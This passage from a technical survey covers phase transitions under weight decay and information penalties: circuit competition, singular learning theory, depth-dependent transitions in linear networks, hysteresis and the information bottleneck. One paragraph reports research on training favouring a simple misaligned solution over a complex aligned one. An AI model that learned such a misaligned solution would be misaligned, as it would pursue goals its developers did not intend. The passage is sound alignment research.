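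*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that dents cannot occur when the set of allowed solutions and all the objectives are convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so this guarantee does not apply, and any particular network may or may not have a dent. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking for one would require first solving the problem with a hard limit. Depth seems to matter. According to *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025), as λ changes, deep networks begin to learn at a first-order transition, while networks with one hidden layer begin at a second-order one.

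*A multiobjective optimization approach to statistical mechanics* (2013) notes that solutions inside a dent can be metastable, meaning that small changes do not improve them although a distant solution is better. Training could settle on one of them even though it is not the best solution at any λ.

### When circuits share the output

So far the network has used one mechanism at a time, but several circuits can contribute to the same output. In Theorem D.4, Varma and colleagues work out how a weight penalty divides the output between them.

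The analysis covers circuits that produce identical scores on the training data. The network's output is a weighted sum of these circuits' outputs, where circuit i has nonnegative weight w_i. P_i is the parameter norm of circuit i when w_i = 1, so a more efficient circuit has a smaller P_i.

The cost of strengthening a circuit depends on a scaling exponent, κ. In a network of κ layers with ReLU neurons and no biases, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c to the power κ. Doubling the output of a one-layer circuit therefore requires parameters twice as large, while a three-layer circuit needs parameters only 26% larger. Varma and colleagues accordingly give circuit i a norm of w_i^(1/κ) · P_i, and the objective becomes

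L_data + (λ/q) · Σ (w_i^(1/κ) · P_i)^q

where q is the exponent of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay has q = 2.

Since the circuits give the same scores, L_data depends only on the sum of the weights w_i. Dividing a given sum between the circuits is then purely a matter of cost. The theorem says that at the minimum:

- if κ ≥ q, every circuit except the most efficient has a weight of zero;
- if κ < q, every circuit has some weight, in proportion to P_i^(−qκ/(q − κ)).

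An example with two circuits shows why. Each has a norm of 1, and together they must supply one unit of output under ordinary weight decay. With κ = 1, the penalty on a circuit grows as the square of its weight. One circuit supplying all the output has a penalty of 1, while two supplying half each have a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so sharing the output gives a lower penalty. With κ = 4, the penalty grows as the square root of the weight. One circuit alone still has a penalty of 1, but two supplying half each have penalties of about 0.71, or 1.41 in total, so concentrating the output in one circuit gives a lower penalty.

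When κ is below 2, the first small contribution from any circuit adds almost nothing to the penalty, so even an inefficient circuit has a share. The division is optimal when one more unit of output would add the same penalty whichever circuit produced it. When κ is above 2, each additional unit from a circuit adds less penalty than the one before, and the penalty always rises least when the largest circuit supplies the next unit.

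Varma and colleagues simulated grokking using two circuits with norms of 1 and 2 and κ = 1.2. Under ordinary weight decay, these values give an exponent of −2.4/0.8 = −3, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/8 and the circuits produce 8/9 and 1/9 of the output. This mixture needs about 92% of the squared norm that the efficient circuit would need alone. With the same norms and κ = 1.5, the efficient circuit produces 98.5% of the output, and with κ of 2 or more it produces all of it.

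The two cases give very different results when the circuits are almost equally efficient. If the norms are 1 and 1.01, κ = 1.2 gives shares of 50.7% and 49.3%, but any κ of at least 2 gives 100% and 0%. If one circuit's norm gradually rises past the other's, as happens to a memorizing circuit when training examples are added, the mixture shifts gradually with κ = 1.2. With κ of 2 or more, the best solution switches completely when the norms are equal.

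λ does not appear in the formula for the shares in either case. A stronger penalty reduces the total output, and therefore the network's confidence, but each circuit's share stays the same unless the penalty is strong enough to reduce every weight to zero. The theorem therefore implies that, among circuits with identical training outputs, changing λ cannot switch the mechanism or even shift the mixture. The retraining experiments by Varma and colleagues are consistent with this.

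The form of the penalty affects how much of the output each circuit produces. Under an ℓ1 penalty, q is 1, so the most efficient circuit produces all of the output even in a one-layer network, where weight decay would split it 4/5 to 1/5 between circuits with norms of 1 and 2. A circuit can also have the smallest penalty under one form but not under another. Four weights of 0.25 and a single weight of 1 have the same sum of absolute values, but their sums of squares are 0.25 and 1. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives this as one reason why small networks trained to compute the logical AND of pairs of inputs learned a dense circuit. About half of the networks' weights had one positive value and the rest had one negative value, whereas most weights were zero in an earlier theoretical design.

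### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

The most demanding assumption is that the circuits produce identical outputs on every training example, including the scores for wrong answers. A memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit in a small arithmetic network may come close to this. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that in a language model, many circuits contribute different things, such as spelling, grammar or arithmetic, and none fits the training data perfectly alone. Their errors therefore differ, so the size of λ matters again, as it did in the menu.

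The theorem also uses the same κ for every circuit, though circuits in one network can span different numbers of layers. Suppose that, under ordinary weight decay, producing an output of w incurs a penalty of w² in a one-layer circuit and 2w in a two-layer circuit. The one-layer circuit adds less penalty at first, so it produces all of the output up to a total of 1. Each further unit adds less penalty in the two-layer circuit, which therefore produces half of a total of 2 and four fifths of a total of 5. A weaker penalty allows a larger total, so lowering λ gradually increases the two-layer circuit's share. The main mechanism changes as a result, although both circuits rank the same answer first on every training example. This example is hypothetical, but it requires only that circuits of different depth compete.

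The scaling rule is exact only for simple networks, and biases or a transformer's skip connections make it inexact. The theorem also assumes that the circuits share no parameters and do not interfere with each other, and that training changes only their strength. In practice, training also builds and improves the circuits, which changes their norms.

The theorem describes the best solution, which training may not reach. When κ is greater than q, each circuit alone is a local optimum, because a tiny contribution from an unused circuit adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. A network that starts with the less efficient circuit can therefore stay with it. Varma and colleagues found that results depended on the starting point in practice. One network trained from random weights on about 2,000 examples reached 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already generalized kept that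 accuracy after retraining on only 800 to 1,000. The timing of weight decay may also matter. In the simplified transformer of *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), circuits for memorizing and for reasoning develop at different rates, and weight decay steers the network towards reasoning if it acts between their characteristic times.

An optimizer can concentrate a computation in few neurons for reasons unrelated to the theorem. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that 24% of the MLP neurons (those outside the attention heads) were nearly unused in a 30-million-parameter language model trained with Adam and an L2 penalty. Balancing the decay across neurons reduced that share to 1.3% and lowered the loss on new text. With AdamW, the share was 0.9%. Finding a small circuit in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that a small circuit was the best solution.

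Even for well-defined mathematical tasks, no theory yet predicts which circuits will appear at a given regularization strength. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem for networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group, a generalization of modular addition. These networks can use several building blocks, and which ones they use varies between random seeds. Nobody has derived how the probability of each selection depends on the strength of weight decay.

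### More data as a weaker penalty

Bayesian statistics has its own version of the trade-off, in which the number of training examples, n, does much of the work of λ. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights, and combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. The posterior probability of a setting θ is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n · L(θ)), where L is the average loss per example. If the prior is a bell curve around zero with variance σ², the most probable setting minimizes

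L(θ) + ‖θ‖² / (2σ²n)

With the cost written as ½‖θ‖², this is an L2 penalty of strength λ = 1/(σ²n). Doubling the data halves the effective penalty.

The single most probable setting is not all that counts, because a region with many fairly good settings can have more total probability than a narrow region around a better one. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, compares whole regions by their free energy, the negative logarithm of that total before normalization. Lower free energy means more probability. For a region around a particular solution it is approximately

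F ≈ n · L + k · log n

Here k is the learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. (The literature usually writes it as λ.)

The logarithm comes from the volume of parameter settings that fit almost as well as the solution. Suppose the settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's take up a volume proportional to ε^k. With n examples, the posterior concentrates on settings with an excess loss of up to about 1/n. Their volume is about n^(−k), and its negative logarithm is k · log n. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that when each of a model's d parameters has a distinct effect, k is d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for comparing models. Neural networks have many settings that compute the same function, so k can be much smaller. Levine's example has two parameters and a loss of a²b², which is zero whenever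 either parameter is zero. Its k is 1/2, whereas counting parameters would give 1.

Dividing the free energy by n gives L + (log n / n) · k, which has the same form as the menu's total, with log n / n as the penalty strength and k as the cost. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, state the resulting condition. The posterior prefers a simple but less accurate solution until

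log n / n < (difference in loss) / (difference in k)

and the complex, more accurate one after that. With a loss gap of 0.001 and a complexity gap of 5, the preference flips near n = 54,500. With half the loss gap, the flip comes near 117,000. If the losses are equal it never comes, just as no positive λ favours the costlier of two equally accurate mechanisms.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) classifies such flips as first-order transitions, but at finite n they happen over a range of dataset sizes. In the example, the odds shift from about 20 to 1 in favor of the simple solution at 51,200 examples to about 20 to 1 in favor of the complex one at 57,800.

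Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them. Its weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, and two of its solutions are a pentagon, which represents five of the inputs, and a hexagon, which represents all six. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a k of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a k of 8.5. After adding a term for the prior, the researchers predicted a flip from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples. When they sampled from the posterior, the flip occurred between 600 and 700.

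The prior term links this result to weight penalties. The hexagon needs larger weights, with ½‖θ‖² about 2.75 higher, so the prior delays it. Without that term, the formula would put the flip near 445 examples; with a prior twice as strong, it would be near 750. For sample sizes between 445 and 750, changing only the strength of the prior could therefore change the preferred shape. Chen, Lau and colleagues varied the data, not the prior, but *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) describes models in which the posterior undergoes a phase transition as a setting of the prior changes. The weights it favours before and after the transition may be far apart.

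Gradient descent does not sample from a posterior, so these flips may not appear in ordinary training. Chen, Lau and colleagues never observed the change from pentagon to hexagon during training, even though it was clear in the posterior. They suggest that the two shapes may be too far apart or the barrier between them too high. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

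Carroll and colleagues found that the behavior of transformers with 2.65 million parameters partly agreed with the formula. The networks learned to predict numbers from examples of a linear rule drawn from a fixed set. They could memorize the set or use a general method that works for any rule. With up to 128 rules, the networks ended up memorizing. In the upper part of that range they used the general method first, which fits the formula because that method is simpler but less accurate. The estimated k of the memorizing networks also rose with the number of rules and overtook that of the general method at about the right point. But with 362 rules or more, the networks never switched from the general method to memorizing, although the formula predicts that they eventually would. The formula's simple form also does not explain grokking, in which a network moves from a complex solution to a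 simpler one with the same loss.

The effective penalty can also depend on the size of the network. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a similar Bayesian model to their transformers and found that the complexity penalty fell exponentially as the MLP layers became wider, making wider networks more likely to memorize. The same λ may therefore favour one mechanism in a small model and another in a large one.

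*You Are What You Eat* (2025) applies the trade-off to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. It considers a simple, misaligned solution competing with a complex, aligned one. If the misaligned solution fits the training data slightly worse, the formula favours it at first, then favours the aligned one once there is enough data. If both fit equally well, more data of the same kind will never reverse the preference, so developers would need examples on which the two solutions differ.

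## Phase transitions under weight decay in networks of different depth

For most networks, nobody has managed to check whether the trade-off curve between error and penalty has a non-convex region. Linear networks are an exception because they can be solved exactly. Their number of layers determines whether weight decay produces a jump.

### Hidden layers and the order of the transition

A linear network multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another, with no nonlinear step such as ReLU in between. Extra layers do not let it compute anything a single matrix could not, but they change how large the squared weights must be for a given output, and therefore how the best solution responds to λ.

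*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) classifies transitions by how the minimum of the penalized objective changes with λ. A transition has order k if the k-th derivative of this minimum with respect to λ is the first to jump. The first derivative equals the penalty of the best solution before multiplication by λ, so this penalty jumps at a first-order transition and has a kink at a second-order one. A zeroth-order transition would be a jump in the minimum itself.

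Ziyin and Ueda's theorems cover linear networks that predict a single number, with an L2 penalty and random noise in the hidden neurons. Their order parameter is the size of the last layer's weights, scaled by the width of the network. When it is zero, the network outputs zero for every input, which they call the trivial phase. The transition between the trivial phase and learning depends on the network's depth.

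| Hidden layers | Transition as λ changes |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| One | Second-order, where λ equals the signal strength |
| Two or more | First-order, at some positive λ |
| Limit of infinitely many | Zeroth-order, at λ = 0 |

The signal strength is ‖E[xy]‖, the length of the vector found by averaging input times target over the data. It is large when the inputs predict the target well. The critical λ does not depend on the number of weights in a network with one hidden layer, but it does depend on the size of the network when there are more hidden layers, a case for which Ziyin and Ueda give no formula.

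They also prove that no network of finite depth, linear or nonlinear, has a zeroth-order transition. So if the final penalized loss jumps between neighbouring values of λ, some runs must have missed the best solution.

In experiments, Ziyin and Ueda found a second-order transition near λ = 0.45 in networks with one hidden layer, close to the predicted value, and a first-order transition near λ = 0.15 in networks with two hidden layers. Networks with tanh, a smooth nonlinearity, had transitions of the same orders. The theory may not extend to ReLU networks, because it relies on the network being almost linear when its weights are near zero, and ReLU has a corner at zero.

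Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, repeated the comparison with sigmoid networks, another smooth type. Their abstract mistakenly swaps the two orders, assigning the first-order transition to networks with one hidden layer, but their results agree with the theorems. As λ rose, the error changed smoothly with one hidden layer and jumped with two.

### Why a third weight produces a jump

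The effect of depth already appears in a chain of n single weights whose product p should equal 1. (Here n counts weights, so the chain has n − 1 hidden layers.) The objective is

(1 − p)² + λ(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

For a given product, the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights have the same size, p^(1/n). The sum is then n · p^(2/n), and the objective becomes

(1 − p)² + nλ · p^(2/n)

With one weight, setting the derivative to zero gives the product p = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks smoothly as λ rises but never reaches zero.

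With two weights, the penalty is 2λp, proportional to the product p, and the minimum is at p = 1 − λ. As λ increases, the product falls steadily to zero at λ = 1 and stays there. The signal strength in this example is 1, so the result matches the theorem.

With three weights, the penalty is 3λp^(2/3), which rises steeply at first and then flattens. A minimum away from zero has to satisfy

λ = (1 − p) · p^(1/3)

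It ties with the solution p = 0, whose total is 1, when

3λ = (2 − p) · p^(1/3)

Together these give 3(1 − p) = 2 − p, so p = 1/2 and λ is about 0.397. As λ rises past this value, the best product jumps from 1/2 to 0. The error jumps from 0.25 to 1 and the sum of squared weights drops from 1.89 to 0, while the total stays at 1.

The same steps for any n above 2 show that the best product jumps from (n − 2)/(n − 1) to zero at

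λ* = (n − 2)^(1 − 2/n) / (n − 1)^(2 − 2/n)

A chain of four weights jumps from 2/3 to zero at λ* ≈ 0.272, and a chain of ten jumps from 8/9 to zero at λ* ≈ 0.101. In a very long chain of n weights, λ* is close to 1/n, so any positive λ makes an infinitely deep network trivial.

The jump comes from how the error and the penalty change near zero. If all the weights have the same small value w, the product wⁿ lowers the error by about 2wⁿ and adds nλw² to the penalty. With two weights, both terms are proportional to w², so which is larger depends only on λ. With three weights, the gain is proportional to w³, and for small enough w the penalty outweighs it however weak λ is. Zero is therefore always a local minimum, and a network cannot leave it by a series of small improvements. On a graph of error against penalty, this appears as a dent next to the solution at zero. The penalty is proportional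 to the product raised to the power 2/n, and in the theorem by Varma and colleagues the same exponent determines whether one circuit takes over the whole output.

A different penalty removes the jump. Ziyin and Ueda suggest raising the norm of the weights to the power n + 1 instead of squaring it, so that the gain always exceeds the penalty for small weights. In their test, the trivial phase disappeared even at very high λ. The jump to zero therefore results from combining a squared penalty with depth, not from the task alone.

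### Hysteresis

Training can stay at a local minimum after another solution has become better. In the chain of three weights, the learned solution exists only while some p satisfies λ = (1 − p) · p^(1/3). The right-hand side has a maximum of about 0.472, at p = 1/4. For λ between 0.397 and 0.472, the learned solution is therefore still a local minimum, although the zero solution has a lower total loss.

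Suppose an experimenter raises λ in small steps and starts each run from the previous run's weights. The product shrinks gradually to 1/4, then collapses to zero when λ reaches 0.472. If the experimenter then lowers λ, noiseless gradient descent leaves the weights at zero, because zero remains a local minimum at every positive λ. This dependence on whether λ is rising or falling is called hysteresis, and it is stronger in deeper networks.

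| Weights in the chain | λ where the best solution jumps | Product just before that jump | λ where the learned solution vanishes | Product just before it vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.50 | 0.472 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 0.67 | 0.385 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.89 | 0.290 | 0.44 |

With ten weights, an upward sweep would put the transition at nearly three times the λ at which the best solution changes.

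Starting every run afresh does not solve the problem, because the result depends on the initial weights. At λ = 0.1, three equal positive weights shrink to zero if they start below about 0.1 and grow if they start above that. Ziyin and Ueda found the same sensitivity in a network with two hidden layers. They drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of either 0.3 or 0.01, and over a wide range of λ one of the two led to the worse solution. Larger initial weights favoured learning, while smaller ones favoured the trivial phase.

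Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) compared training from fresh random weights at each weight decay strength λ with sweeping λ upward. In their two-hidden-layer networks, the transition came at a clearly lower λ with fresh weights than in the upward sweep. Near the transition, some networks collapsed while others trained at a similar λ still learned the task.

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) examine how long a network can stay trapped. They trained a linear network with three layers of weights on data with two features to learn, always at the same λ. From random weights, it learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). From a solution with only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then learned the second abruptly. From the trivial solution, it needed more than 10,000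 epochs to learn both.

The networks escaped because ordinary training estimates each step from a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise occasionally pushes the weights over the barrier between two minima. When Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate, the logarithm of the escape time grew in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate. A modest cut in the learning rate can therefore make an escape take longer than any practical training run. The paper gives λ as 0.32 in its text and 0.03 in a figure caption, so the exact value is less certain than the delays. Ersoy and Wiesner offer such escapes as an explanation of grokking, but their networks were trapped only because the researchers had started them in the minimum they later escaped.

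Sweeping λ upward, sweeping it downward and training from scratch at each value can give three different critical strengths, and none of them is necessarily the λ at which the best solution changes. If all three agree, hysteresis is probably small.

### Features disappear one after another

Most tasks involve more than one thing to learn, and a stronger penalty can remove them at different points. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, worked out when this happens in linear networks with several outputs. In their analysis a feature is a pattern in the inputs that predicts a pattern in the outputs, and it has a strength s, which measures how strongly the two vary together. (Mathematically, the features are the singular directions of the covariance between inputs and outputs, and the strengths are its singular values.)

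If the input patterns that predict the outputs also vary independently of each other, the objective splits into a separate problem for each feature. For inputs with a variance of 1, each problem is the chain of weights again, with a target of s instead of 1. With one hidden layer, a feature fades to zero at λ = s. With two, the best solution drops it at about 0.397 · s^(4/3), and an upward sweep drops it at about 0.472 · s^(4/3). Ladewig and colleagues use three features with strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.30 as an example, for which the formulas give these critical values of λ:

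| Feature strength | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers, best solution | Two hidden layers, upward sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.371 | 0.441 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.095 |

As the weight decay strength λ increases, the network loses features in order from weakest to strongest. With two hidden layers, it loses each feature abruptly, so the error rises in steps.

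The formulas assume unlimited data. A finite training set has slightly different feature strengths and so slightly different critical values. When Ladewig and colleagues averaged over thousands of random training sets for a network with one hidden layer, the transitions blurred.

The loss of digits that Ersoy and colleagues observed fits this cascade, although their networks were nonlinear, with two hidden layers of 128 sigmoid neurons. Some of the five main transitions removed several digits at once and others only one, and closer inspection revealed smaller transitions. Raising the learning rate tenfold did not move the transitions. Ersoy and colleagues trace the jumps to regions where the unpenalized error curves downwards, like the top of a hill, and they measured such curvature close to one of the transitions. Since they raised λ step by step from zero, their critical strengths probably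 lie above the points where the best solution changes, which they note is typical.

Ladewig and colleagues reanalysed these digit networks using effective rank, which roughly counts the independent directions that a layer's weights use. At high λ, the effective rank was similar in every layer and jumped at the transitions, as in a linear network. Below a λ of about 0.02, it varied more between layers and the jumps disappeared. Ladewig and colleagues conclude that a linear description fails in this range. The networks also fit their data best there, so the theory describes how a network collapses under too much weight decay better than it describes a network that works well.

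When a network represents very many features, the loss of any one may be too small to notice. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained small networks to compress 1,000 features into between 10 and 100 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a network can represent only a few features, each with its own dimension, or represent more by having them share dimensions (superposition). Stronger weight decay smoothly reduced the share of features that the networks represented. But at any one strength, the feature vectors mostly had lengths near 0 or near 1, so a typical feature was either absent or present. The smooth decline may therefore consist of many separate features being lost at different strengths of weight decay.

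This experiment comes closer to a change of mechanism, since weight decay altered how the networks stored features and not just how many they kept. However, the change was visible in the loss, which was lower in networks with more superposition at the same size. The sweep also mixed two penalties. Liu and colleagues used strengths from −1 to 1, and the negative values pull each feature's vector towards a length of 1, which ordinary weight decay never does.

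### Losing a feature and switching mechanisms

The other transitions, like the loss of digits, remove an ability without replacing it with another mechanism. The three-weight chain's error quadruples at the jump, so a developer who tested the model would notice immediately.

The linear theory has no rival mechanisms, because a network can learn each feature in only one way. Ladewig and colleagues show that, at a given λ, all minima that keep the same features compute the same function and differ only by rotations inside the network. A solution that keeps a weaker feature while dropping a stronger one is unstable, because a small change in the weights starts to exchange the two and lowers the loss. In this theory, a small change in λ can have an abrupt effect, which a silent swap between mechanisms at a critical λ would require, but the theory provides no example of such a swap.

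A lost feature could still go unnoticed if it was redundant. Suppose two features support the same answer on every familiar input, and a stronger penalty removes the weaker one. The loss might then show only on unusual inputs, where the two features would support different answers. None of these experiments tested for this.

Conversely, the main source of an output can change without any phase transition. Linear regression has no hidden layer, so by Ziyin and Ueda's theorem it has no transition at any positive λ. Suppose the target is y = x₁ + 0.4x₂, where the two inputs are independent with a mean of zero and variances of 1 and 4. The best coefficients are

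1/(1 + λ) for x₁ and 1.6/(4 + λ) for x₂

An input's typical contribution is its coefficient times its standard deviation, which is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. At λ = 0 the contributions are 1 and 0.8, so x₁ matters more. At λ = 1 they are 0.5 and 0.64, so x₂ matters more. The order changes at about λ = 0.36, but both contributions change smoothly throughout. Networks with one hidden layer can behave similarly. Ladewig and colleagues found that when the input patterns are not independent, the direction of each feature turns gradually as λ changes, so the network relies on a different combination of inputs at each value of λ.

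### Side effects of weight decay on training

Changing λ also changes how training proceeds, which makes sweeps harder to interpret. The clearest case is batch normalization, which rescales the signals entering each neuron to a standard mean and spread. Multiplying the weights before it by any positive number leaves the output unchanged. Shrinking those weights can therefore make the penalty on them arbitrarily small without increasing the error, so the penalty doesn't favor one function over another.

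Weight decay affects networks with batch normalization even though only the direction of the weights matters in a normalized layer. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), it raised the accuracy of one such image classifier from 73.6% to 77.7% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. A training step of a given length turns a short weight vector further than a long one, so weight decay raises the effective learning rate by keeping the weights small. This rate is roughly proportional to η/‖θ‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights. Without decay, the weights grew and the effective learning rate fell tenfold in the first 50 epochs.

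Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training a network without weight decay on its normalized layers and rescaling each layer after every epoch to match its size in a network trained with decay. The rescaling did not change the network's predictions, but it recovered almost all of the gain in accuracy. This is strong evidence that, in these networks, changing λ mostly changes the effective learning rate. A higher learning rate also makes training noisier, which can help a network escape a local minimum. A different λ could therefore lead to a different mechanism even where the penalty itself favours neither.

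Weight decay also affects the curvature of the loss. Gradient descent with learning rate η starts to overshoot when the largest curvature, known as the sharpness, exceeds about 2/η. Training usually raises the sharpness to around this limit and then keeps it there. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found that weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness in every type of network they tested. In convolutional networks, it also damped the oscillations that follow.

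In simpler, fully connected ReLU networks, the effect of λ was abrupt. Weight decay hardly changed the level at which the sharpness settled until it reached a critical strength, beyond which the level kept falling. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the sharpness settled at about 80, although the standard calculation predicts 99.98. Saether and colleagues call this a phase transition, but it is a transition in the path of training, and they report no change in what the networks compute. A researcher who used curvature as the order parameter could mistake it for a switch in mechanism. The networks were small and each training step used all the training data, so the critical strength may not exist in large models.

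Strong decay also lengthened training. Above λ = 0.025, the sharpness had not settled by the end of the longest runs Saether and colleagues could manage, so stopping every run at the same step can mislead at both high and low λ. Longer runs at high λ would reduce that problem, and rescaling the weights as Zhang and colleagues did would show how much of any remaining difference comes from the effective learning rate.

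## Compression limits in rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck

In a network with batch normalization, weight decay can shrink the weights without changing what the network computes. An information penalty is harder to reduce without such a change, because it applies to what a representation (the values a network or code stores in place of the input) retains from the input. The theory of these penalties predates deep learning, and in several cases it gives the exact penalty strength at which the best representation changes.

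### Mutual information and the rate-distortion function

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. A digit chosen uniformly at random from 0 to 9 has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The mutual information between two quantities is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. Learning whether the digit is odd or even leaves five possibilities and about 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between the digit and its parity is 1 bit.

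Claude Shannon founded rate-distortion theory, which studies compression that loses some detail. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MP3 files, which save space by leaving out frequencies that people usually cannot hear. The rate is I(X;Z), the mutual information between the input X and its compressed version Z. The distortion D is the average error in reconstructing X from Z, and the rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate that allows an average error of D.

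To find a point on this curve, one minimizes

distortion + T · rate

where T is the penalty strength. For squared error and an input that follows a bell curve with variance σ², R(D) = ½ ln(σ²/D), with the rate in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The minimum is then at D = T/2, provided that this is below σ². With σ² = 1 and T = 0.5, the best code has an error of 0.25 and keeps 1 bit. As T rises, the rate falls smoothly, and it reaches zero at T = 2σ². Above that, the best code ignores the input and always gives the average.

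### How clusters split as compression relaxes

The same threshold appears in clustering, where an algorithm summarizes many data points by a few centres. *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems* (Rose, 1998) describes a method that assigns each point to each centre with a probability proportional to exp(−squared distance/T). When T is very high, every point belongs almost equally to every centre, and all the centres lie at the average of the data, so there is effectively one cluster. Lowering T makes the assignments more definite, and a cluster splits when T falls to twice its variance along the direction in which its points are most spread out.

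Suppose half the points are at −1 and half at +1, so the variance is 1 and the critical T is 2. Two centres at −m and +m are in balance when

m = tanh(2m/T)

When T is 2 or more, the only solution is m = 0, so the centres coincide. At T = 1.9 they lie at about ±0.38, and at T = 1 at about ±0.96. As T falls below 2, the number of clusters jumps from one to two, but the centres move apart gradually from zero, as in a second-order transition.

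More complicated data splits several times in sequence. Rose's example has six groups of equal spread, and as T fell the method found one cluster, then two, and so on up to six. Once T matched the spread within the groups, no direction was preferable to any other and the clusters broke up into many, with 19 in a later snapshot. The thesis *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization* calculates the threshold exactly for the first split but only approximately for later ones, because their variances depend on how the earlier splits divided the data.

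Lowering T slowly also helps avoid poor solutions. On another dataset with six groups, Rose ran a standard clustering algorithm from 25 random starting points. It reached its best error of 6.4 only once and got stuck at 12.5 in 80% of runs, while annealing reached 5.7. A cluster below its critical T is unstable, so a tiny disturbance separates its centres. In a deep linear network, by contrast, the weights stay trapped at the zero solution even as λ falls.

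### The information bottleneck

Squared error counts every detail of the input, whether or not it is useful. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, counts only what helps to predict a target Y. It minimizes

I(X;Z) − β · I(Y;Z)

A larger β means weaker compression, unlike a larger λ, because dividing the objective by β gives a penalty of strength 1/β on I(X;Z). Since Z depends only on X, it cannot contain more information about Y than about X. When β is below 1, the best representation therefore keeps no information about X.

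Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the problem exactly for inputs and targets that jointly follow a bell curve. The best representation consists of weighted sums of the inputs, plus noise. The weights come from canonical correlation analysis, a standard method that pairs directions in the inputs with directions in the targets so that each pair correlates as strongly as possible. A direction with correlation ρ to the target enters the representation at

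β = 1/ρ²

Correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 therefore enter at about 1.23 and 4. The formulas of Chechik and colleagues also give the information that the best representation keeps at each β:

| β | Bits about the input, direction with ρ = 0.9 | Bits about the input, direction with ρ = 0.5 | Total bits about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 0 | 0.99 |
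| 10 | 2.63 | 0.79 | 1.25 |

Each direction enters with a weight of zero and then grows, so these transitions are second-order. Just above a threshold, the objective has two minima, one with the new weights and one with their signs reversed. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, and Ladewig and colleagues note that the successive loss of features under weight decay has a similar description. *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (2023) found the same threshold values of β when two other families of measures replaced Shannon's measure of information, although the best representations differed.

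Weight decay and the information bottleneck can remove the same features in opposite orders. In a linear network with one hidden layer, a feature is kept until the weight decay strength λ reaches its covariance with the target, which depends on the scale of the input as well as on the correlation. Suppose two input directions each predict a separate target with a standard deviation of 1. The first direction has a correlation of 0.9 with its target and a standard deviation of 1, while the second has a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3. Their covariances with the targets are 0.9 and 1.5, so increasing weight decay removes the more strongly correlated direction first, while increasing compression removes it last.

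### Transitions and the learning of classes

Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, extended the threshold to any kind of data, including images with class labels. They define a transition as a value of β above which the best representation so far changes from a minimum to a saddle point, so that some small change to it lowers the objective. They prove that this happens at β = 1/ρ², where ρ is now the strongest correlation, linear or nonlinear, that remains between X and Y given Z. In classification, each transition should allow the representation to distinguish at least one more class, so they conjecture that the number of transitions is at most one less than the number of classes.

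This definition covers only transitions that begin with a small change. If a very different representation became better while the current one remained a local minimum, the condition would not be met. The theory therefore does not predict first-order switches between distant solutions, which are the most relevant kind when one mechanism abruptly replaces another.

The predictions were most accurate for a small example with three possible inputs and three classes, where the predicted thresholds of 2.07 and 5.62 matched the numerical solutions. At the first threshold, the representation began to separate one input from the other two, and at the second it began to separate those two from each other.

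Wu and Fischer used the handwritten digits 0 to 3 from MNIST and randomly changed some labels, more often for some digits than for others. The theory predicted three transitions. Two closely matched the values of β at which networks began to learn 3s and 0s, but the networks learned 1s earlier than predicted. The networks learned the digits in order from least to most label noise (2, 3, 0, 1).

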